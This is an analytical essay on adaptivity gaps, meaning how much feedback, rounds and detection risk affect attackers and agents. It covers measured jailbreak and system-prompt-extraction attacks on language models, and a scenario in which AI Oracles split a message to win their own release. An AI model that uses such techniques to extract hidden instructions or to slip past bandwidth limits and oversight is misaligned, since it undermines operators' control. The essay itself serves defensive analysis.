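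Language models do not automatically make good use of informative replies. Xu and colleagues had the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet play Battleship and Minesweeper with written feedback. An agent that generated several hypotheses and rated possible moves against all of them generally scored higher than one that formed a single hypothesis and acted on it. Both agents received the same kind of feedback, so the better one gained by reasoning differently about it.

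### Following a trail

An agent that searches through files often gets the third kind of reply in the table, because each record names the next. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a customer record identifies an account, the account identifies a policy, and the policy points to an exception that decides the case.

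In their formal version, the trail has D lookups, each of which could lead to any of K records, and the last record contains an answer of β random bits. An agent that follows the trail needs D + 1 reads. An agent that must choose all its reads in advance faces K^D possible final locations, and M reads include the right one with probability at most M/K^D. If it misses that record, it knows nothing about the answer. To be wrong with probability at most δ, it therefore needs at least

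(1 − δ − 1/β) K^D

reads. With ten possibilities at each of four lookups, an answer of 100 bits and a tolerance for being wrong half the time, this is 4,900 reads, against five for the agent that follows the trail.

Kratsios and colleagues prove a similar separation for learners that must reconstruct an unknown function. In two dimensions, the function is a landscape over a square. One quarter of the square has a bump at its centre, one quarter of that quarter has another bump, and so on for L levels. At each level, an adaptive learner measures the height at the centres of all four quarters, subtracts the bumps it has already found and moves into the quarter with the new bump. With ten levels, it recovers the whole landscape in 40 measurements.

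A learner with fixed measurement points needs at least 4⁹, or 262,144, measurements. With fewer, it leaves at least one of the small squares at the ninth level unmeasured. Two landscapes that differ only in where the last bump lies within that square then give identical measurements, so the learner's reconstruction of at least one of them is off by at least half the height of a bump. In d dimensions, a learner that sees results as it goes needs 2^d·L measurements, while one with fixed points needs at least 2^(d(L−1)). The advantage remains when the learner is a neural network of limited size, because choosing the next quarter takes only a simple calculation.

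Both results assume that every reply is accurate. They measure different things, since Li and colleagues average over random trails, while Kratsios and colleagues consider the worst-case landscape.

### Correlated results without a chain

Correlation can make the gap unlimited even in a task with no stages. Suppose a fault entered a program somewhere in a series of 1,000 versions and remained in every later version. As with the money box, a developer who keeps testing the middle of the remaining range can discard about half the possibilities with each test, and needs at most ten tests.

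Golovin and Krause illustrate the adaptivity gap with n items in a row and a hidden threshold that is equally likely to be in any of n + 1 positions. Testing an item shows whether the threshold lies above it. To locate the threshold, the tester must test at least one of the two items next to it. In any order fixed in advance, the first n/4 items include one of these with probability at most 1/2, so the expected number of tests is at least n/8. Binary search, which uses each result to choose the next item, needs on the order of log n tests.

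Golovin and Krause conclude that the adaptivity gap is at least of order n/log n, even for adaptive submodular functions. Their theorem concerns *min-sum cover*, which measures how long a strategy takes to collect its value by adding up the value still missing after each step. Their example gives the same gap for the expected number of tests needed to reach the full value. In that example, the value is the total probability of the hypotheses the tester has ruled out, which has diminishing returns in the adaptive sense. Diminishing returns therefore do not keep the gap small when results are correlated and performance is measured by effort.

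The theorem does not cover the problem of collecting the most value with a fixed number of probes. Golovin and Krause had no lower bound for the gap in that general problem, but Asadpour and Nazerzadeh's example, in which one probe reveals the location of a prize, gives a lower bound that grows with n. *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) limits the gap for correlated items too, but the limit weakens as the problem gets further from diminishing returns.

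A lock with N combinations and S digits per wheel has log N/log S wheels, so for fixed S the thief who listens needs on the order of log N tries. The ratio is therefore of order N/log N, as it is for the threshold, and is exponential only in the number of wheels.

### When the attacker cannot work out the next step

The thief needs no skill to interpret a click. In other tasks, the replies determine the right next step, but working it out takes more computation than the attacker can do. This is why the small network in Kratsios and colleagues' hidden-location case gains nothing by adapting.

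Golovin and Krause describe a treasure hunt with the same obstacle. A treasure is hidden in one of many locations. Many maps supposedly show where it is, but only one is genuine, and solving a puzzle identifies which. Each map is encoded so that reading only a small part of it reveals nothing, so the searcher can't check them all by reading a little of each. A searcher with unlimited computing power can read and solve the puzzle, then read the right map, and always find the treasure. A fixed plan includes only a tiny share of the possible locations.

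The puzzle depends on the permanent of a large matrix, a sum over all the ways of pairing its rows with its columns. Golovin and Krause prove that no fast algorithm can come close to the unlimited searcher's result, even with a much larger budget. The proof assumes that the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly hard classes of problems, does not collapse to its second level.

Short-sighted planning can have a similar effect in a much smaller problem. *Depth or Description?* (Sengupta, 2026) studies an agent that may ask questions before it decides. A hidden switch determines which of two groups of yes-or-no facts matters, and the agent's task is to say whether the number of yeses in that group is odd. It gains 1 for a correct answer, loses 1 for a wrong one and may abstain.

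With three facts in each group, a penalty of 0.03 per question and at most four questions, the best plan is to ask about the switch and then about the relevant group. This earns 0.88. The best fixed set of questions covers one group and earns only 0.41, because half the time it is the wrong group. The gap, as a ratio, is about 2.1. But an agent that looks only one or two questions ahead finds nothing worth asking, since neither the switch alone nor any two facts give any information about the answer. It abstains and earns nothing, which is worse than using the fixed set.

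An agent can avoid much of this search if it knows which hidden fact determines the rest. Sengupta also scored questions by how much they reveal about the underlying cause of the answers, including the switch. In a benchmark where one feature shows which others to read, this method selected that feature first in every run and reached 95.9% accuracy with seven questions. Searching three questions ahead reached 88.5% with about 6,600 times as much work. The scoring method depends on a suitable description of the cause. On the switch problem, it did badly when the fitted description recorded every fact separately, but matched a full search when the description contained only the switch, the relevant group and the answer.

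Adapting can also help a learner with limited computing power when it wouldn't help an unlimited one. In another case from Kratsios and colleagues, a function has peaks at known points and one extra peak elsewhere. The height of the first peak gives the extra peak's position, and the heights of several others determine its height through a very complicated formula. An unlimited learner can calculate the extra peak's position and height from measurements at the known points, so it doesn't need to adapt. A network of limited size cannot evaluate the formula, but if it can adapt, it can use the first peak's height to locate the extra peak and then measure that peak directly. With a large enough network, the error can be as small as desired, while a network of the same size with fixed measurements has an error of at least half the greatest possible height.

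A programmer does much the same when they run a program to see what it prints because they can't predict that from the code. This feedback substitutes for ability, so it should help weak models more than strong ones. A strong model can predict more of the intermediate results, which improves its fixed plans and reduces the advantage of seeing those results.

In the treasure hunt, by contrast, the gap grows as the model becomes more capable. A weak model gets nothing from the clues, while a strong model uses them to solve the puzzle, so the adaptive strategy improves while the fixed plan remains poor. Greater ability can therefore raise or lower the gap, depending on whether the difficulty lies in predicting the result of a step or in deciding what to do with it. A test in which a weak model gains little from feedback does not show that a stronger model would also gain little.

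### How many real tasks resemble the lock

One objection is that mathematicians designed these examples to make fixed plans fail. Li and colleagues describe their own result as a worst case, and note that an agent doesn't need adaptive reading when it can tell from the request which records matter.

Their experiments show a much smaller advantage. Their system predicts what an action would do in a live workspace without carrying it out, so that an agent can compare 16 courses of action and execute only the most promising. For each prediction, the model could read the workspace up to six times. In one version it chose each read after seeing the previous result, and in the other, with a roughly equal token budget, it specified all its reads at once.

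With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, adaptive reading raised the success rate on office tasks from 58% to 63% (a ratio of 1.09) when a task involved one application, and from 20% to 35% (a ratio of 1.77) when it involved three. Across two models and eight groups of tasks, the largest ratio was 1.9, for the smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on the hardest tasks in a simulated set of everyday apps. The advantage generally grew with task complexity, as the theory predicts, but was far below K^D.

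The exact sizes of the gains deserve some caution, because in seven of the eight groups both models gained exactly the same number of tasks from adaptive reading. That is an odd coincidence for two such different models.

The theory assumes that all K possibilities at each lookup are equally likely, but folders in a real office have sensible names. Suppose a model predicts the right choice at each step with probability q, independently of the other steps. A plan of L steps written in advance then succeeds with probability q^L, and feedback can multiply that by at most 1/q^L. With four steps and q = 0.9, the plan works 66% of the time and the limit is 1.5. With q = 0.5 the limit is 16, and with the lock's q of 0.1 it is 10,000. Even for a model that predicts well, feedback can make a substantial difference on long tasks. At q = 0.9, a plan of 20 steps works only 12% of the time, so feedback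 could make success up to eight times as likely.

Some software has behaved almost exactly like the clicking lock. A careless password check compares the letters one at a time and stops at the first wrong one, so it takes slightly longer when more of the first letters are correct. An attacker who can measure the difference reliably can find a password of eight lower-case letters, one of about 209 billion possibilities, in at most 208 guesses. In practice, the attacker has to repeat each guess many times because the timings are noisy. Programmers prevent the attack by making the check take equally long for every wrong password, so the attacker learns only whether each guess is right.

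Breaking into a network can also involve following a trail. The password for a second machine may be in a file on the first, and an intruder who has never seen that file cannot put the password into a script. But the intruder can write a script that opens the file, extracts the password and tries it on the second machine. Such a script is itself an adaptive strategy. A model can therefore provide much of the benefit of interaction by answering a one-shot query with a program that reads each result and chooses the next step by a simple rule. An agent that stays involved adds most when nobody could have written the rule beforehand, for instance because the file is in an unexpected format.

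Laboratory work also has stages, but how closely it resembles the lock depends on when the worker can test the results. If there is a test after each stage, the worker can see which stage failed, correct it and continue. If the only test comes at the end, the worker learns little about why the procedure failed and may have to search through combinations of possible mistakes.

Jailbreaks may not involve a hidden sequence of stages. Many different prompts can produce the same forbidden answer, so an attacker with a fixed list of well-chosen prompts may often succeed. The gap between this attacker and one who sees the model's replies is then small, even if every refusal explains what was wrong with the request.

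## How the amount of feedback and the number of rounds limit the gain

An operator can rarely change the attacker's task, but can often control how much feedback the attacker gets and how soon. For example, a service may return one kind of error message instead of ten, or answer requests in an overnight batch instead of immediately. Either restriction limits how much the attacker gains by adapting, even on tasks where the adaptivity gap would otherwise be unbounded.

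### Guessing the replies in advance

If the replies in an attack can form at most M different transcripts, some fixed sequence of queries succeeds at least 1/M as often as the best adaptive strategy, so the adaptivity gap is at most M.

To prove this, take an adaptive strategy that makes no random choices. For each possible transcript t, the strategy takes a definite list of steps, L_t. Whenever the strategy succeeds with transcript t, a second attacker who follows L_t without looking would have succeeded too, because the same steps produce the same replies and the same result. Hence

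P(adaptive strategy succeeds) = Σ P(it succeeds with transcript t) ≤ Σ P(L_t succeeds) ≤ M × P(best list succeeds),

where both sums run over the M transcripts. Random choices don't change the bound, since they only mix strategies of this kind. An attacker who can't tell which list is best may draw one at random, which amounts to guessing all the replies in advance. This attacker still succeeds at least 1/M as often as the adaptive one.

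Only replies that can change a later step count towards M, so the reply to the last step never counts. If every failure brings the same "not yet", there is only one transcript to guess, so the bound on the gap is 1, which is also the actual gap. For the money box with three turns, the adaptive player uses two replies of "higher" or "lower", so M is 4 and the bound guarantees that some fixed plan achieves at least a quarter of the adaptive player's success. The best fixed plan achieves 3/7 of it, because a player who guesses the wrong transcript may still hit the right number.

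Replies that carry b bits in total, the equivalent of b answers of yes or no, can form 2^b transcripts.

| Bits of feedback in the whole attack | Largest possible gap | Least success of the best fixed plan if the adaptive one succeeds 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 30% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1 in 2 × 10³⁰ |

The bound is a strong guarantee when the attacker receives only one bit of feedback. If the best fixed plan succeeds 1% of the time, that attacker succeeds at most 2% of the time. With ten bits, the bound is still useful when fixed plans almost never work, since a chance of one in a million can rise only to about one in a thousand. With 100 bits, it rules out nothing of practical interest. A language model that chooses among 100,000 tokens (words and parts of words) can in principle convey 100 bits in seven tokens, so a one-sentence refusal may convey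 more than that.

No better bound holds for every task. For example, a login page might display a random b-bit code after the first step and require that code as the second step. An adaptive attacker always gets in, while a fixed plan gets in with probability 2^-b.

Most replies are much less useful than such a code, and many lead to the same next step. M can therefore be the number of different lists of steps a strategy might produce, which may be far smaller than the number of different replies. For example, an attack program might sort every reply into one of three kinds and have a prepared message for each. Over five messages it can produce at most 3⁴ = 81 lists, however long the replies are, so some fixed list does at least 1/81 as well as the program. This limit doesn't apply to a person who reads the replies and writes new messages.

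### Making up for feedback with more queries

A fixed plan can also make up for missing feedback by using more queries. Canonne and Gur (2017), in *An Adaptivity Hierarchy Theorem for Property Testing*, describe this for algorithms that read a few positions of a huge object to decide whether it has some property or is far from having it. If every answer is yes or no, 2^q − 1 fixed queries can replace q adaptive ones, so 7 can replace 3, and 1,023 can replace 10. The adaptive algorithm's possible queries form a decision tree with q levels and 2^q − 1 nodes. The fixed algorithm makes the query at every node, then uses the answers to find the path the adaptive algorithm would have taken.

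The number of extra queries needed without feedback is often much lower and depends on the problem. Canonne and Gur cite a result for dense graphs, networks that contain a large share of all possible links. If an adaptive algorithm needs q queries on such a graph, a fixed one never needs more than about q². In networks of n points with only a few links per point, an adaptive algorithm can test some properties with a constant number of queries, while a fixed one needs at least on the order of √n.

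Another bound depends on the number of different queries available. Boreale and Pampaloni (2015), in *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries*, study attackers who try to learn a secret from a stateless system, meaning one whose reply to a query doesn't depend on earlier queries. If the system accepts A different queries, then for any adaptive attack, some fixed list of queries at most A times as long reveals as much. This is because a list that makes each of the A queries k times gets enough replies to reconstruct whatever an adaptive attacker would have seen in k queries. For a database that accepts 12 different queries, a fixed list of 240 therefore reveals as much as 20 adaptive queries.

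Boreale and Pampaloni conclude that it may be enough to test such a system against fixed attacks. Their bound doesn't help with a chatbot, which accepts a practically unlimited number of different messages and whose replies depend on the conversation so far.

### Guessing in cryptography

Cryptographers use the same argument to prove that systems are secure. *On the Adaptive Security of Graph-based Games* (Klein, 2021) distinguishes *selective* from *adaptive* security. In a proof of selective security, the attacker must announce some choices, such as whose messages to decrypt, before the attack begins. In a proof of adaptive security, the attacker may make those choices after seeing the public keys and some stolen secret keys. Selective security is usually much easier to prove.

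The prover can turn an adaptive attacker into a selective one by guessing. If the attacker's choices amount to n bits, the prover guesses them at the start, runs the adaptive attacker and discards the run if the guess was wrong. The guess is right with probability 1/2^n, so an adaptive attacker with advantage α yields a selective one with advantage α/2^n. Therefore, if no selective attacker can have an advantage above ε, no adaptive attacker can have an advantage above 2^n ε. Here the prover guesses the attacker's choices instead of the replies, but the argument is the same because the replies matter only through the choices they lead to.

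Suppose the selective proof limits the attacker's advantage to 2⁻¹²⁸. If the choices amount to 40 bits, the limit for an adaptive attacker is 2⁻⁸⁸, which is still negligible. If they amount to 128 bits, the limit is 1, so the proof no longer guarantees anything. Designers can compensate with longer keys, but these make the system less efficient.

Klein describes a way for the prover to guess fewer bits. Proofs of this kind often turn the real system into a harmless one through a series of small changes. If each change depends on only m of the n bits, the prover guesses only those m bits, and the loss falls from 2^n to the number of changes times 2^m.

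One of Klein's examples is a chain of keys in which each key encrypts the next, and the attacker chooses the order of the keys during the attack. With N links, guessing the whole order introduces a factor of 2N × (N + 1)!. Klein reduces this to 3^(log₂ N) × N^(log₂ N + 1) by arranging the changes so that each involves at most log₂ N + 1 links. For 64 links, the factor falls from about 10⁹³ to about 3 × 10¹⁵.

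This method first appeared in *Be adaptive avoid overcommitting* (Jafargholi, Kamath Hosdurg and colleagues, 2017). Hofheinz, Kastner and Klein (2023) later offered an alternative. Instead of guessing, the prover rewinds the attacker and runs it again until the attacker's choices fit the proof. The prover can do this because the attacker in a proof is a program.

These factors are the tightest proven limits on an adaptive attacker's gain, and the real gain may be far smaller. Klein shows that for some protocols certain types of proof must lose nearly as much as the known ones do, but leaves open whether any actual attack exploits the difference.

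A similar counting argument applies in statistics, where analysts often choose each test after seeing the results of earlier tests on the same data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) bounds how much those results can reveal about the particular dataset by the number of bits needed to describe them. An analyst who receives fewer bits is less able to fit the next test to chance patterns in the data.

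### An AI that may give only a few answers

Some researchers have proposed limiting how many bits a powerful AI can send. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers an Oracle, an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. Because such an AI might still manipulate the people who read its answers, the paper describes a *low-bandwidth Oracle* that can choose only from a list of answers its designers believe to be safe. In the extreme case, it can answer only yes or no.

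The guessing bound limits the risk if people react only to the answer itself. Suppose the Oracle chooses from a list of M answers. A random draw from the same list would pick the Oracle's choice with probability 1/M, so the Oracle can make a disaster at most M times as likely as a random draw would. With 32 possible answers, or 5 bits, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster from a random answer, the chance with the Oracle is at most 32 in a million.

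A series of short answers can exceed any such limit. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of designers who trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one Oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the remaining 5. The two halves may form a dangerous message even if each is safe alone, and both Oracles would gain if that message led to their release. The designers can prevent this by verifying the first half, rewarding the first Oracle and shutting it down before asking the second. This works only for questions whose parts can be checked separately.

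A single Oracle that answers many questions poses the same problem if it cares about future rewards, because it can spread a message over several answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require that the Oracle care only about the reward for its next answer. Without that condition, twenty 5-bit answers add up to 100 bits, and the guessing bound is no longer useful.

### Acting in rounds

An attacker may also receive full replies but have few chances to act on them. A *round* is a batch of steps that the attacker chooses together before seeing all their results. A fixed plan has one round, and a fully adaptive strategy starts a new round after every step.

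In the example of the faulty program with 1,000 versions, a few rounds are enough to get by with far fewer tests. The developer knows that the last version is faulty and wants to find the first faulty one. In a single round, the developer has to test all 999 earlier versions. Three rounds take only 27 tests, because nine evenly spaced tests reduce the 1,000 candidates to 100, nine more reduce these to ten, and another nine find the version.

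| Rounds | Most tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 999 |
| 2 | 62 |
| 3 | 27 |
| 10 | 10 |

Going from one round to two saves 937 tests, while going from three to ten saves only 17. If each test takes a day and the tests in a round can run at the same time, the developer may well prefer 27 tests in three days to ten tests in ten days.

*Improved Bounds for Testing Forbidden Order Patterns* (2017) finds a similar trade-off in checking whether a long list of numbers contains three that appear in the order low, high, middle. With r rounds, about n^(1/(r+1)) queries are enough for a list of n numbers, ignoring smaller factors. For a million numbers, that is about 1,000 queries in one round, 100 in two and 32 in three.

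### The last missing password

The faulty program's test results are correlated, but the number of rounds can matter just as much when all items are independent, if the attacker has to complete a task and pays for each step. In the formal version, called *stochastic submodular cover*, the attacker collects items whose contributions are uncertain until a value with diminishing returns reaches its maximum, Q, while trying to keep the expected cost low. Agarwal and colleagues count value in whole numbers, so if the goal is to collect 1,000 passwords, Q is 1,000. When the goal is to cover n separate things, as in this example, the problem is called *stochastic set cover* and Q equals n.

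Suppose an intruder needs all n passwords of a company. The intruder can steal passwords one at a time, or steal a backup that contains all but one, with the missing password equally likely to be any of them. An adaptive intruder steals the backup, sees which password is missing and steals that one, which takes two thefts. An intruder with a fixed order steals the backup and then steals single passwords in a preset order until the missing one is found, which takes (n + 3)/2 thefts on average. For 1,000 passwords, that is 501.5 thefts, about 251 times as many as the adaptive intruder needs. The gap is of order n, as in an example from Agarwal and colleagues.

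Two rounds remove the gap in this case because the intruder needs to look only once. A harder case, adapted from the construction Agarwal and colleagues use to prove their lower bound, has 10,000 passwords in 100 departments of 100. The backup contains every password except those of one random department. Each department also has a file of all its passwords except a random one. An adaptive intruder needs three thefts, taking the backup first, then the missing department's file, then the last password.

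With only two rounds, the intruder can learn which department is missing but must then work through that department's passwords in a fixed order, which brings the total to about 52 thefts. With one round, the intruder must steal single passwords until the right one of all 10,000 turns up, which takes about 5,000 thefts. Relative to the adaptive attack, the intruder therefore needs about 1,700 times as many thefts with one round, 17 times as many with two, and the same number with three.

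In general, the worst-case ratio between the cost of the best r-round strategy and that of the best adaptive one is about Q^(1/r).

| Rounds | Q = 1,000 | Q = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 10 | 100 |

These numbers are rates of growth and leave out smaller factors. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the worst case is at least of order Q^(1/r)/r³. *The Power of Adaptivity for Stochastic Submodular Cover* (Ghuge, Gupta and Nagarajan, 2021) proves that it is at most of order Q^(1/r) log Q. For three rounds, r³ is 27, so the lower bound is of little use unless Q is large.

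In each round, the algorithm of Ghuge and colleagues divides the amount still missing by at least Q^(1/r), where Q is the target and r is the number of rounds. With three rounds and a target of a million, at most 10,000 units are missing after the first round, at most 100 after the second and none after the third. Within a round, the algorithm scores each item by how much of the remaining value it would add per unit of cost, averaged over the possible results of the items already on the list. It adds the item with the best score and repeats this until all items are listed, then probes them in that order until the missing amount is small enough for that round. It takes account of which items succeeded only when it makes a new list for the next round.

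This kind of round still lets the attacker stop as soon as it succeeds. If all the steps of a round ran at the same time, the last round would have to include every remaining item to guarantee success. Ghuge and colleagues therefore show how to convert their algorithm into one that uses simultaneous batches and accepts a small chance of failure.

When items are correlated, Ghuge and colleagues show that the r-round gap is about s^(1/r), where s is the number of possible states of the world, again apart from smaller factors. They also show that the gap can be that large even when Q is 1. The faulty program has 1,000 possible states, so the numbers in its table shrink in the same way.

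Typical problems need few rounds of feedback. Ghuge and colleagues tested their algorithms on covering problems with about 1,200 items and on diagnosis problems with 400 to 10,000 possible states, and found that six or seven rounds were nearly as good as full adaptivity. If an operator delays replies so that an attacker gets only six rounds a day, this might therefore barely reduce the value of the feedback, though it would still slow the attacker down.

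A trail in which each record gives the location of the next is an exception, because every round is needed. Canonne and Gur's main example uses a list of n numbers, each giving a position in the same list. The task is to start at the first number, follow k jumps and find out whether the last number is even. An algorithm with k + 1 rounds can read one number per round. With one round fewer, it has to guess a jump. In their version, which also protects the list with an error-correcting code, losing that round raises the number of queries from about k to order n.

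### Nearly everything or everything

The gaps for password thefts are large because they measure the effort needed to get every password. With a budget of two thefts, the adaptive intruder obtains all 1,000 passwords. An intruder with a fixed plan steals the backup and one other password, and obtains 999.001 on average. The adaptive intruder therefore gets only 1.001 times as many passwords, although the fixed plan takes 251 times as much effort to get them all from the same company with the same backup.

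According to Agarwal and colleagues, the gap in value for a fixed number of thefts stays within the earlier limit of about 1.58, whatever the size of Q, but the gap in effort grows with Q. This is because a fixed plan may need far more effort to get the last unit than to get all the others together.

The right measure depends on what the attacker can do with an incomplete result. A thief who sells 1,000 passwords loses almost nothing if one is missing, so feedback hardly matters. But if the missing one is the administrator password that an intruder needs to go further, the other 999 may be useless, and the right measure is the gap in effort.

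### Bits leaked per query

The guessing bound counts every bit that a reply could carry, whether or not it helps the attacker. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) instead estimates how much a reply reveals about a particular target, using *mutual information*, the average reduction in uncertainty about one thing from seeing another. If the target is the result of a fair coin toss, a reply carries 1 bit about it when it reveals the result and 0 bits when it is unrelated to the toss.

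The researchers attacked seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three versions of OLMo 2 and two of Llama 4. They tried to extract the system prompt (the hidden instructions a developer gives a model), to jailbreak the model, and to recover texts they had made it unlearn. The attacker saw the model's answer, either alone or with its written reasoning, its logits (the scores from which a model computes the probability of each possible next token), or both.

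The fixed attacks paraphrased prepared requests until one worked. The adaptive attacks used two established methods, PAIR and GCG. PAIR revises a prompt based on the replies, and GCG searches for effective strings of tokens. Each attack could make at most 2,000 queries. The researchers trained a small language model to estimate the mutual information between what the attacker saw and whether the attack succeeded.

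An attacker who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries. Seeing the logits reduced this to about a hundred, and seeing the full reasoning reduced it to a few dozen. Kaneko and Baldwin estimate that showing the full reasoning leaks about half a bit more per query than showing the answer alone. If the number of queries needed is inversely proportional to the leakage per query, a fall from 1,000 queries to 30 means that the answer alone leaked only about 0.015 bits per query.

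They tested for this proportionality by plotting the number of queries against the leakage on logarithmic axes. A slope of −1 means that doubling the leakage halves the number of queries. For the adaptive attacks, the average slopes of the seven models lay between −1.03 and −0.97. For the fixed attacks, they lay between −0.32 and 0.26, so doubling the leakage raised or lowered the number of queries by at most about a fifth.

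Kaneko and Baldwin report that none of the adaptive slopes differs significantly from −1, but for DeepSeek-R1 the smallest p-value among the three tasks is 0.039, below the usual threshold of 0.05. This is weak evidence against the pattern, since about one in 20 such tests would fall below 0.05 by chance even if every true slope were exactly −1. The slopes also stayed near −1 when the researchers made the models' outputs more or less random. Less random outputs leaked less and required more queries.

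The slopes of the fixed attacks are flat partly because of the design. An attacker who paraphrases prepared requests does not use logits, so showing logits cannot reduce the number of queries. The adaptive and fixed attacks also differ in more than their use of feedback. GCG normally relies on gradients, which come from inside the model rather than from its replies, and PAIR uses a second model to write better prompts. The difference in their results therefore does not measure the adaptivity gap. Comparing levels of disclosure is more informative because the attack methods stay the same.

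### A theorem that fails for a single clear answer

Kaneko and Baldwin also present a theorem. If each reply leaks at most I bits about the target, they state, any attacker who wants a probability of error of at most ε needs at least

log₂(1/ε) / I

queries. A simple case contradicts this. Let the target be the result of a fair coin toss, and let the system answer truthfully when the attacker asks for it. The reply leaks 1 bit, and the attacker knows the result for certain after one query. According to the theorem, an error of one in a thousand would take ten queries, and an error of zero would take infinitely many.

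The formula still fails when the replies are noisy. If each reply is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it leaks 0.53 bits, and by the theorem an attacker needs at least 19 queries to reach an error rate of 0.1%. But an attacker who asks nine times and accepts the majority answer is wrong only 0.09% of the time. With noisy replies, the number of queries needed does grow in proportion to log(1/ε), but the constant is smaller than 1/I.

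The mistake is in the use of Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates errors to remaining uncertainty. To name a target with few errors, an attacker must have removed most of the initial uncertainty, H. Fano's inequality therefore gives

N × I ≥ H − (the uncertainty that an error rate of ε permits).

Kaneko and Baldwin put an upper bound of log₂(1/ε) on the permitted uncertainty and conclude that N × I is at least log₂(1/ε). But the permitted uncertainty is subtracted from H, so an upper bound on it yields only N × I ≥ H − log₂(1/ε), which becomes weaker as ε shrinks.

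Used correctly, the inequality gives two results. For a target with two equally likely values,

N ≥ (1 − h(ε)) / I, where h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

This is 0.92/I for an error of 1% and never exceeds 1/I, which agrees with the coin toss. For a secret with K equally likely values,

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I.

Kaneko and Baldwin also derive this second formula, which is sound. For a secret of 100 bits, an error of 1% and one bit per reply, it gives a minimum of 98 queries. Their general formula, which fails for short targets, gives only a weak bound for long ones, such as seven queries in this example.

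For adaptive attackers, I must be the most information that any reply can leak at any point in the attack. Kaneko and Baldwin define I by the attacker's uncertainty at the start, which can make its value too low. Suppose a 100-bit key is in one of four files, and the target is the key and its location, 102 bits in total. Opening a file at random reveals about 26 bits on average, because the file contains the key only a quarter of the time. An attacker who first reads an index learns the location, which is 2 bits, and can then get the other 100 bits in a single reply. That reply leaks more than 26 bits because the attacker already knows which file to open.

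The guessing bound avoids this difficulty because it depends on the number of possible replies, not their average content. An attacker who receives no replies correctly guesses a random H-bit secret with probability 2^(−H). With b bits of replies, that probability is at most 2^(b−H), however the attacker adapts. After ten bits of feedback about a 100-bit key, for example, the chance of guessing the key is at most 2^(−90). Mutual information is the better measure when replies are long but reveal little about the secret.

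The measurements don't depend on the theorem. In the experiments, no adaptive attack needed fewer queries than log₂(1/ε)/I, but a better attack could, because this isn't a true lower bound for a target with two values. The experiments found that the number of queries was inversely proportional to leakage for two attack methods and seven models. This is compatible with the correct bounds, which also contain 1/I.

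These bounds apply most directly to extracting a system prompt or unlearned text, where the attacker has to discover information the system contains. In a jailbreak, the attacker needs a request that works and may find one on the first try without learning anything about the model. Hiding the model's reasoning and logits may slow the search, but a bound based on leaked bits cannot guarantee that a jailbreak will take a minimum number of queries.

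## When failed attempts cannot be undone or are noticed

In most of the examples so far, a failed step only wasted the attacker's time. Under those conditions, needing a thousand queries instead of a hundred is just a nuisance. But if any query can lock an account, crash a server or alert the operator, an attack that needs a thousand of them may be hopeless.

### Environments with and without resets

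Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, distinguish two kinds of environment. In a *stateful* environment, past actions affect what happens later and the attacker cannot return to the starting point. One of their examples is a login page that locks an account after several failures. In a *non-stateful* environment, the attacker can restore the starting state or has many identical copies. For example, an attacker with a program file on their own computer can run it, crash it and start again as often as they like.

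The same secret may be open to attack in both ways. Someone guessing a password at the login page may get only five tries before the account locks, but someone who has stolen the server's file of scrambled passwords can test guesses on their own computer, with no lockout and nobody to notice the failures.

Wei and colleagues model an attack as a series of runs. Within a run, the agent acts, sees the result and acts again, up to a maximum number of steps. Each new run begins in the original state. A stateful environment allows only one run, so the attacker can't sample repeatedly or use a failed run to write better instructions for the next. The agent can still adapt within that run, but it can't undo a mistake.

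Feedback can be more valuable when failed attempts cannot be undone. Suppose a server has one of two equally likely configurations, and the attack that works against each permanently crashes the other. With resets and two tries, an attacker can use both attacks and always succeed, so feedback adds nothing. Without resets, a fixed plan succeeds half the time, while an attacker who can look up the configuration first always succeeds. The ratio of success with feedback to success without it therefore rises from 1 to 2. If looking up the configuration has a probability r of causing a lockout, the attacker who looks first succeeds with probability 1 − r, so looking improves the odds only if r is below one half.

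If the only reply to each failure is "not yet", the gap stays at 1 even when failures do lasting damage, because the adaptive attacker's attempts do the same damage as those on the matching fixed list.

### How a risk of detection limits the number of tries

Suppose each failed try has a probability of at least q of alerting the operator, who then ends the attack. The attacker certainly makes the first try, makes the second with probability at most 1 − q, the third with probability at most (1 − q)², and so on. The expected number of tries is therefore at most

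1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + … = 1/q.

If q, the chance that a try raises the alarm, is 10%, the attacker gets at most ten tries on average. This holds for both adaptive and fixed strategies, as long as the attacker can't use the replies to find tries that are less likely to raise the alarm.

With repeated sampling, each try succeeds with probability p. Let S be the probability that the attack ever succeeds. Either the first try works, or it fails unnoticed and the attacker is back where they began, so

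S = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)S, which gives S = p / (p + q − pq).

A jailbreak that works 1% of the time is certain to work eventually if failures go undetected and the attacker keeps trying. If each failure carries a 10% risk of detection, and detection ends the attack, the overall chance of success is only 9.2%, no matter how many attempts the attacker is willing to make. Detection also makes other safeguards more useful. Without it, lowering the success rate per attempt only delays the attacker. With a 10% risk of detection per failure, cutting that rate from 1% to 0.1% reduces the overall chance of success from 9.2% to 1.0%.

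The combination lock with four clicking wheels shows how detection affects both an attacker who learns from the replies and one who works through a list.

| Chance that a failed try raises the alarm | Most tries on average | Repeated sampling with p = 1% | Thief who listens | Thief with a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 100 | 50% | 81% | 1% |
| 10% | 10 | 9% | 13% | 0.1% |

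An alarm lowers both thieves' chances, but it lowers them far more for the thief with the list. If each try has a 10% chance of setting it off, listening makes success about 130 times as likely, although the listening thief still fails seven times out of eight. With ten wheels, the ratio is in the millions, but the lock is fairly safe from both thieves because the one who listens succeeds 0.5% of the time and the other about one time in a billion.

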